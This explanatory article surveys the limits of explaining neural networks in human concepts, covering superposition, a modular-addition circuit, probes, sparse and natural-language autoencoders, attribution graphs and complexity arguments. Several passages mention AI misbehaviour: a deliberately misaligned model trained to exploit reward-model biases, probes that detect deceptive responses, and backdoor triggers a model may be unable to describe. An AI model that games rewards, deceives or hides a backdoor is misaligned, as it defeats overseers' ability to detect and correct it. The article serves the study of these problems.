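# The limits of explaining AI models in human concepts

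## What does it mean to explain a neural network in human concepts?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines how a network works. It gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, and the network's method is implicit in those numbers. Researchers have recovered a few such methods almost completely and described them in terms a person can follow. But training does not require the method to be one that people would recognise. A network may use a huge number of small rules, concepts that nobody has a word for, or a method that nobody could describe much more briefly than by listing the numbers. It is an open question what "explaining the network" could mean in those cases.

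### Weights, neurons and features

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers the calculation produces along the way for a particular input. A neuron is a single unit of a layer. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results, and, in a very common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a step called ReLU). Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight exactly and still not understand what the network is doing.

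Some philosophers would object to calling such a network unexplained. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a full list of the weights, together with the input, explains an output because the output follows from them. In their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. Interpretation then means turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

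To explain a network in human concepts, researchers need units larger than a single weight. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found many that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. A feature is a pattern of activation that represents one such thing. It may be found in a single neuron or in a fixed mixture of several, which researchers call a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For instance, the curve detectors take input from earlier detectors for lines and cruder curves, and feed into later ones for circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues checked their interpretation of the curve circuit by setting all its weights by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

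The same classifier contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no subtle property in common. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. They make a network harder to explain because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each has to be read as twenty-five connections, one for each pair of meanings. In 2026, researchers again disagreed about how much of a problem these neurons are in large language models.

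A popular explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one activation h carries two features, A and B. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and h = A − B. A positive h means that A is on, and a negative h means that B is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because h is then zero, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on for only one input in ten thousand, so rare features can share an activation with few errors.

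In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found superposition in small networks, meaning that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. It was very unclear to them how much of this carries over to real networks, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still left open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two features at right angles do not overlap, but if they sit at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both.

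Researchers also haven't settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the properties of an input that people understand, but decided against it because if AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first. Elhage and colleagues preferred to count any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

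An explanation of a network can fit every example examined so far and still be wrong. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the case of a network that seems to have learned the concept "airplane". The network may instead be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and testing it on photographs of planes would not reveal which. "Airplane" is a plausible explanation, but it is faithful only if it matches how the network actually computes its output. Checking this requires a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as showing the network a shiny tube that is not a plane. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that some method can read the feature's value from the activations better than by guessing. The highest, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the explanation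 to predict how changes that were not used in fitting it affect both the inside of the network and its output.

### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete successes so far involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models, with 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those quickly but failed on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, it began to get nearly all of them right, so it must have learned some general method.

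To add 100 and 50 modulo 113, a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 because the total is too large, leaving 37. The network turns the numbers into angles, as if 0 to 112 were spaced evenly round a circle. The number 100 sits at about 318.6 degrees and 50 at about 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9. The full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the result lands at 117.9 degrees, where 37 sits.

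In the network this takes three steps. The input weights convert a number a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many times the numbers wind round. The middle of the network then produces the coordinates of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

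sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Last, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but in practice wrong answers that land next to the right one score almost as high. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost the same as the right answer. At k = 35 it lands nearly on the opposite side of the circle from the right answer and scores −0.99. With all five circles weighted equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

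The best evidence that this explanation is more than plausible comes from experiments in which Nanda and colleagues altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the neuron layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that seem to account for the whole result. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing only those ten made the network do worse than uniform guessing. In addition, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

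The explanation is short, a few lines for a network with 200,000 weights, and it uses concepts that people have had for centuries. It also lets someone predict which deletions will hurt performance. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. Of the explanation's three features, only prediction is part of that definition. Brevity and familiar concepts are a means to such understanding, but their absence would matter a great deal because they may be the only means people have.

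Even this explanation was incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the neuron layer and what comes out, but not how ReLU neurons, which do not multiply, produce the products that the identities require. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) filled the corresponding gap for a related network, which averages the two points on the circle. The average points halfway between the two angles, so the neurons have to double its angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running every possible input, which Yip and colleagues regard as no understanding at all of how the layer works. They found that each neuron shifts the halved angle by its own amount, applies ReLU to the cosine, and writes to the output with almost exactly twice that shift. The shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so summing over the neurons approximates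 an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The integral equals two thirds of the cosine that the network needs.

Some limits would remain even after further analysis. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort, even though a single circuit solves the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that other training settings produce different circuits for the same sums, so the explanation applies only to this network and similar ones.

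### Four situations

Other networks may be harder to explain in human concepts. The four situations described next are a working classification that does not come from any of the works named here, and their main examples are invented.

Some networks run a short algorithm that can be described in known concepts. For example, a network that labels years as leap years or ordinary ones might have circuits that test for divisibility by 4, 100 and 400. That description would be a nearly complete explanation of the network. The addition network also runs such an algorithm, but the known concepts a network uses may not be the ones researchers expect. Researchers understood the addition network's use of angles only in retrospect.

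A network that guesses a person's country from their surname might contain forty thousand rules of thumb. For example, a name ending in "-ov" counts towards Bulgaria and Russia, and a double "a" counts towards Finland and the Netherlands. Each rule is easy to understand, but dozens apply to each name and favor different countries, so a reader can't predict the network's answer from anything much shorter than the full list. Papers often call such a collection a "bag of heuristics".

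A different difficulty arises when a network uses a concept that people lack but might learn. Suppose a network predicts which factory pumps will break down from one quality of their hum, a relation between overtones that engineers have no word for. The algorithm is very short, but stating it doesn't help anyone who can't hear that quality. An engineer might learn to hear it after a few hundred recordings. Something like this happened on a small scale when Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, slowly varying patterns on the other. The neurons confused them at first because they had not thought of this feature before, but they found it simple once they learned what it was. The contrast helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background.

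A network may also have no description much shorter than itself. Suppose someone trains a network to reproduce the record of a million coin tosses, with the number of the toss as input and heads or tails as output. The description "it has memorised a list" is true and brief, but it doesn't help predict any single answer. A description that did predict the answers would almost certainly be about as long as the list. Erasmus and colleagues could still point to the weights as an explanation of each output, but that wouldn't help anyone understand the network better.

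Real networks will presumably be mixtures, and it is hard to tell from outside which situation one is looking at, because the answer depends partly on what the investigators think of trying. A network can seem to lack a simple description because they chose the wrong vocabulary, as happened with multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply had found every frequency in use at once, which suggested an algorithm less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplication has its own natural order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 has an exponent (its discrete logarithm), and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. The number 2 is 3², 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5.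 With the numbers in that order, the analysis finds only a few frequencies and shows that the network is adding the exponents.

### Olah's conjecture of 2019

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, made an early guess about which of these situations to expect as models grow more capable. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation, and Olah replied that it was pretty accurate. The evidence for the guess dates from 2019.

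Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. With more capacity, he thought, the concepts become clearer again. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected this improvement to last until models reached roughly human performance. After that, he supposed, they would start using concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

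Olah was fairly hopeful about the downward part of the curve. Asked in the comments about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, he guessed that it has abstractions human players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort, though he called this wild speculation. Further along the curve, he thought such abstractions would be extremely useful to anyone who learned them but increasingly hard to learn. He was therefore predicting concepts that people might learn with increasing effort, rather than networks that have no short description. Hubinger was even more hopeful. He thought the decline might appear only because the curve assumes an unaided human reader, and that with an "amplified" overseer instead, interpretability could level off or keep rising.

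All this rested on Olah's belief that people could translate a whole network into understandable and faithful code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. In the same comments, his colleague Gabriel Goh offered a working test of faithfulness, which was that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. On the later scale of Shi and colleagues, this is a claim of substitution, two levels below mechanistic faithfulness, because a replacement can preserve the network's behaviour but compute it differently.

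Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a curve. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, granted that such classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but objected that it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that the images that activate a neuron most strongly don't look like anything recognizable if the search for them is broad enough. His other objection holds even if Olah was right about the concepts. People think in concepts that other people find easy to understand, yet neuroscientists still have trouble recovering the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring and chemistry.

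## Where do today's methods rely on human concepts?

Olah's guess was about the concepts inside networks, but whether anyone would notice an alien concept also depends on the tools. Researchers study large language models with methods that turn activations into something readable, and each of the main methods has a step where a person, or another model trained on human writing, supplies a concept. The invented pump network is a good test case for these methods because it predicts breakdowns from one quality of a pump's hum that engineers have no word for.

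### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on another network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents which words are nouns. She labels several thousand words in sentences as nouns or not, runs the sentences through the model and records each word's activations at one layer. A linear probe then learns a weight for each activation and classifies a word as a noun if the weighted sum is above some threshold. If the probe also works on new words, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

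A probe relies on human concepts because researchers choose its labels before training it. It therefore can't find anything that nobody thought to look for. For the pump network, engineers might label recordings by something they understand, such as whether a bearing is worn. If worn bearings often produce the nameless quality, the probe will score well, and the engineers will probably conclude that the network detects worn bearings. If worn bearings don't often produce it, the probe will score close to chance, and the engineers will learn only that they chose the wrong label.

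Probes for deception have had a similarly misleading success. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes probes that told deceptive responses of Llama-3.3-70B from honest ones with an AUC of 0.96 or more. (The AUC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.) But the probes also reacted to some scenarios that were merely about deception, so the direction they had learned was close to the label but not identical to it.

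A label can record something that a person couldn't recognise in the input. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions containing hints, then ran each model again without the hint to find out whether the hint had caused its answer. A probe could then predict this from the activations with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model and the questions. Engineers could likewise label recordings by whether the pump later failed. A probe trained on those labels would very likely succeed, because the network was trained to predict failure, but the engineers would learn nothing about the hum from it.

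### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without anyone choosing labels first. It is a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations by way of a restricted code. Let h be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. For each input it computes how strongly each direction is present, and adds them up to make a copy, ĥ:

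ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

(A constant term is left out here.) In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the strengths f are never negative. The first part is the squared distance between the activations and the copy, and the second makes it costly to use many directions at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. As a result, most strengths are zero for any given input. If a network really does overlap many features and uses only a few at a time, as the superposition hypothesis holds, this should recover them.

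No one supplies a human concept during training. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that directions no one can read would satisfy the training objective equally well. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes a label describing what they have in common. Researchers check the label by measuring how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld add that this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something merely correlated with it, and that the second kind may fail when the data change.

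On the pump network, the autoencoder might do its part perfectly and find a single direction for the hum. The engineers would then get a list of recordings. If they heard nothing in common among the recordings, they would have a numbered feature with no name, which they could still measure, remove or amplify. But if most of the recordings happened to come from old pumps, the engineers might well label the feature "old pump". This would be worse than no name, because nothing would mark the label as a guess.

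The autoencoder also leaves something over before anyone starts naming. If h is (3.0, 1.2) and the active features add up to (2.8, 0.9), the remainder is (0.2, 0.3), and it belongs to no feature. This is the reconstruction error. It could contain features too rare to get a place in the dictionary, structure that doesn't take the form of directions, or noise. Researchers often report its size through the fraction of variance explained:

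FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the copies are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always using the average. An FVE of 0.9 doesn't mean that the features account for 90% of the network's behaviour, because the later layers may depend heavily on the missing tenth or not at all.

Concepts that a sparse autoencoder misses can still be easy for people to understand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on general text at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They then gave it to an AI agent to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had taught that model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training.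 The autoencoder had features for single biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that reward models have known biases. That idea is easy to put into words, but it was presumably too rare in the autoencoder's training text to get its own feature.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how the network gets from one to the next. To trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a replacement for the model's layers of neurons, built from 30 million features, each inactive most of the time. For a given prompt, they then computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final output, and discarded whatever had little effect. The remaining features form the points of the graph, and their influences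 form its arrows.

Even a pruned graph can be very complicated, so researchers have to simplify it. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They labelled the features, grouped those with related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes" such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and drew a diagram of the supernodes. In the diagram, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. Human concepts enter when researchers label the features and again when they group them. The grouping gets less attention but probably matters more, since the finished explanation consists of the groups.

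Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to this kind of simplification. They argue that researchers have to impose abstractions to make a model's internals usable, and that readers may then mistake these abstractions for the model's own. The best answer to this objection is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who settled on their groups of features before testing them. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated a group of California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if the groups existed only in the researchers' minds.

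Still, the experiment is stronger evidence for grouping these features together than for the name given to the group. It shows that the features carry whatever determines which capital the model outputs. In the Texas example, nobody doubts that this is the state. But engineers working on the pump network could swap a group of features between two recordings, see the prediction change from "sound" to "about to fail", and still not know how to label the group.

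Each graph leaves parts of the model's computation unexplained. Features that don't fit into a group are dropped from the diagram. The places where the replacement model departs from the original appear as "error nodes", which Lindsey and colleagues say they can't interpret. The graph also uses the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams covered only a small part of the mechanism. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's companion paper on the method, the largest replacement model had the same most likely next token, or piece of a word, as the original on 50% of prompts.

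Neither of these 2025 figures measures how often the model used concepts that people lack. A graph might be unsatisfying because the crucial step happened in the attention patterns or in an error node, or because it had too many features, even though they were all familiar. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned rhymes in the rest or their features had missed the plans.

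### Descriptions in ordinary English

Natural language autoencoders skip the naming step. The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 uses English text instead of a dictionary. It has two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that description alone. The closer the estimate is to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

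This reward doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and human concepts come in through the preparation. The verbalizer wrote nonsense before it was trained for the task, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most likely be using at that point. They admit that their instructions to Claude were "deliberately" leading. They trained both copies on Claude's guesses, and a penalty during the later training kept the verbalizer's writing close to the same style. In early experiments without the preparation, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The preparation alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

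When no human concept fits, features in a sparse autoencoder stay unnamed and features in an attribution graph stay ungrouped, but a natural language autoencoder still writes fluent English. One built for the pump network might describe the nameless quality as "a tired old machine". If it used that phrase whenever the quality was present, the reconstructor would learn what the phrase stood for. The score would then be excellent, even though engineers would take the phrase to mean that the pump was old.

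Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. One can consistently swap the meanings of words in any natural language autoencoder and have the reconstructor swap them back before it starts. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but someone who reads the text in the ordinary sense now gets different and possibly false information. Šekrst and Geld make the argument by distinguishing between identifying something and describing it. A library's shelf mark is enough to find the right book, but it needn't tell anyone what the book is about.

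An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï recounts, comes close to doing this in practice. They prepared one natural language autoencoder with implausible descriptions instead of the usual ones. After training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. A language model acting as judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard version, whose figure had fallen from 21% during training. A model's judgment of plausibility is a crude measure, but the near-equal FVEs show that reconstruction doesn't select for plausible claims.

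In practice, these descriptions often contain real information. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before any Russian appeared. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which Qwen3-8B had to infer hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

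But the descriptions can also omit information that is present in the activations and easy to put into words. In Denamganaï's experiment with hints, the probe could partly predict from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. Natural language autoencoders wrote 465 descriptions of such activations for one model and 630 for the other, and none mentioned a hint. The lack of a word can't explain this, because "hint" is an ordinary word. These descriptions cover only one position in the text and one autoencoder per model, so a description of another position might have mentioned the hint.

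The descriptions also contain made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied other models and found that the standard training made unsupported details more common. They developed a different training signal that curbs the increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read the descriptions for their general themes and to trust claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. They could establish those rules because they had the input text to check against, but nobody has a comparable text for checking a description of a concept that people lack.

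Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden backdoor, which may be unable to put into words what triggers it. They don't know how much this limits their method. According to Anthropic's one-line summary of a July 2026 paper, carried by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. That finding is about what Claude itself can report, and a separately trained verbalizer might be able to describe more. But it is a reason to expect that much of a model's processing won't be put into words by default.

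### Will the methods work on future models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats this as an open research problem. *Interpretability*, a page of its research agenda, warns that current techniques may not work on future models, which may have alien concepts that people are far from being able to interpret. Some of the difficulty already exists with familiar concepts such as belief. AISI also asks whether researchers who look for what a model believes are instead finding what the model believes the user believes.

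The institute's other worry is that researchers rely heavily on highlighting the tokens on which a feature is active to name it. Today's reasoning models mostly write out their intermediate steps in words, so there are usually tokens to highlight. A future model might reason in latent space, passing activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. Researchers could still record which features were active at such a step, but they would have to work out what the features meant from the words before and after it, or from what happened when they changed the features.

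AISI proposes to stress-test the search for features and circuits in two fields, superhuman chess and foundation models for biology (large models trained on data such as protein sequences). Both seem well chosen, because the models may have learned things that specialists don't know, but researchers can still check their interpretations. If a feature of a chess program seems to mean that an attack will succeed, someone can play on from the positions where it is active. Researchers can test a suspected property of a protein in a laboratory. They have already looked for unfamiliar concepts in the chess program AlphaZero. But the proposed tests address only the worry about alien concepts. Researchers can still highlight squares on a chessboard or amino acids in a protein, so success in either field wouldn't show that the methods work on reasoning that has no words.

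### Could AI agents do the labelling?

One reply is that the problem is a shortage of labour. People are slow, look at only a few examples and give up early, whereas AI agents could study every feature and test and improve their labels. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simple version of this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature in a graph, then sorted the labels into supernodes. This work takes a researcher one to two hours per graph, and their method did it for about 60 cents or less.

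The method did very well on cases that people already understood. Using 15 graphs that people had annotated, Patel and colleagues showed a model the description of a supernode and ten features, only one of which belonged to it. The model picked the right feature 81% of the time for automatically made supernodes of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human ones. The method also found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

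The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had shown that language models add numbers by two routes at once, one that works out exact sums of single digits and one that estimates the total. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions and got 1,885 supernodes, of which only 12 had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after things visible in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign. Yet these groups scored 87% in the test with ten features. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores seem to measure whether a group's features belong together, which they can do without revealing anything about how the model works.

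The method also grouped only 60% of the features in the questions about capitals, and only 22% of the neurons when Patel and colleagues used the model's own neurons instead. They suggest that many neurons don't have a clean concept. That may be true, but they also told GPT-5 mini to leave out anything to do with grammar or sentence structure, so these figures don't measure how many units are unreadable.

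Better agents would help most where a network runs a short algorithm built from known concepts. Addition in Gemma seems to be at least partly such a case, because people have already described its two routes in plain words. GPT-5 mini had no information about where the features were in the network or how they influenced one another. An agent with that information might well have found the routes.

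Agents would make it easier to label a large collection of rules of thumb, such as the surname network's, but they would not shorten the list. They also could not shorten the memorised record of a million coin tosses.

When a network uses a concept that people lack, a label alone is likely to mislead them, because the labelling model will tend to produce the nearest existing phrase. An agent could more usefully try to teach people the concept. For the pump network, it could collect recordings that differ only in the unnamed quality, play them to engineers and check whether they begin to hear it. Whether this worked would depend on the engineers as much as on the agent.

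## Could a network's behaviour have no short explanation at all?

Several researchers have argued that large language models, or at least the interesting part of them, are much like a record of a million coin tosses, which nobody could shorten. Their arguments differ a good deal and support different conclusions.

### The complexity gap theorem

The most exact of these arguments uses Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the output of f for every input. Suppose f gives the result of each toss in a list of a million coin tosses. If heads and tails alternate, K(f) is small, because a one-line program can produce the whole list. If the list records real tosses, K(f) is almost certainly about a million bits, because no program is much shorter than one that contains the list and prints it.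 Switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. There is no general method for computing K(f), but the length of any program that computes f is an upper limit on it.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. The complexity gap theorem states that if

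K(g) < K(f) − c

for a certain constant c, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one input x. The proof is very short. Suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K. It rules out only a perfect explanation shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, and K(f) may be far smaller than the model's file. For example, Nanda and colleagues' addition network has over 200,000 weights, but if it gets every sum right and only its final answers count, its function is just (a + b) mod 113, which takes one line of code. The theorem therefore allows an explanation much shorter than the weights. Nobody knows how long the shortest program is for a large language model.

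An explanation can also fail on a single input and be right about everything else. Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input, from expected error, the average over likely inputs. Suppose an explanation of an image classifier is wrong only about pictures of television static. Its worst-case error is large, but its expected error is practically zero. Someone defending the classifier against attackers would worry about the static, but most people wouldn't. Rao only requires explanations to match the network's outputs, so even a perfect one might not be faithful to how the network computes them.

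Rao's result about approximate explanations concerns functions chosen at random, such as the record of coin tosses. Any one guess at the whole record of a million tosses has a chance of at most e^(−125,000), or about 1 in 2^180,000, of getting at least three quarters of them right. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of up to k bits, so unless k is close to 180,000 bits (about 22 kilobytes), it is practically certain that none of them does that well. The complete list takes only 125 kilobytes. Rao states the result for explanations almost as long as the list itself, but the proof doesn't establish this, and the claim is false because a program that stored three quarters of the tosses and guessed the rest would be wrong about only an eighth of the record.

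Almost all possible functions are like a series of coin tosses and have no short explanation, but trained networks presumably are mostly different. A network can do well on new inputs only if its training examples carry some information about them, and one coin toss carries no information about the next.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. One can always describe such a function roughly by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and listing one output for each. With ten cells along each side, three inputs need a thousand cells, and a hundred inputs need 10^100. Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But a function often has a much shorter description than a list of cells. For example, the average of a hundred numbers is a smooth function, and that short phrase describes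 it exactly.

### Rules that nobody wrote in advance

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that explanations always miss the part of a language model that makes it useful. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model, which Cheng takes to mean that a set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Developers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into IF-THEN rules. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that nobody can explain what a language model can do beyond an expert system.

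The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The historical evidence is about rules that people managed to write in advance from what specialists could tell them, but the claim of equivalence has to cover every readable set of rules, including any that researchers might extract from a network after training. The developers' failure in the 1980s therefore doesn't show that no such rules exist. Nobody told the addition network to use angles, for example, and people recognised the method only afterwards, but they could then write it down.

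A set of rules as capable as any language model does exist. The arithmetic of a single neuron is a readable rule, and enough such rules reproduce the whole model. This set would be useless as an explanation, but it meets Cheng's definition, so the contradiction does not arise.

Cheng also argues that because language, logic and formulas consist of discrete symbols, they can't capture quantities that vary continuously and all affect one another. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut at any moment depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and much else, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng thinks such knowledge can't be written down at any length. But physicists use formulas to describe such quantities, the trigonometric identities that explain the addition network hold for every angle, and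 a model's weights are themselves a finite list of digits.

A program can contain a complete description of itself, and programmers have written many that print their own source code. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Cheng uses to rule out a model explaining itself, doesn't prevent this, because it limits what a formal system can prove.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago (quoted in Hendrycks and Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Decades of failure to find such rules are good evidence for a more modest claim about length, that no short list of rules in familiar vocabulary exists, but much weaker evidence against a long list or rules in a vocabulary that nobody had thought of.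 Cheng also accepts that partial explanations of particular features and circuits are worth having.

### Computational irreducibility

A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is a list of eight results. Rule 110, one of the 256 possible lists, is a well-known irreducible case.

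Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that trained networks work by processes of this kind. He built simple learning systems out of such rules so he could see every step. In one, each position in a grid follows either rule 4 or rule 146, and the goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Wolfram changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. This easily produced solutions, but different runs found different ones, and most had no mechanism that he could identify. He points out that a person could construct a simple solution by putting a single instance of rule 146 in the right place, but the random search normally doesn't find it.

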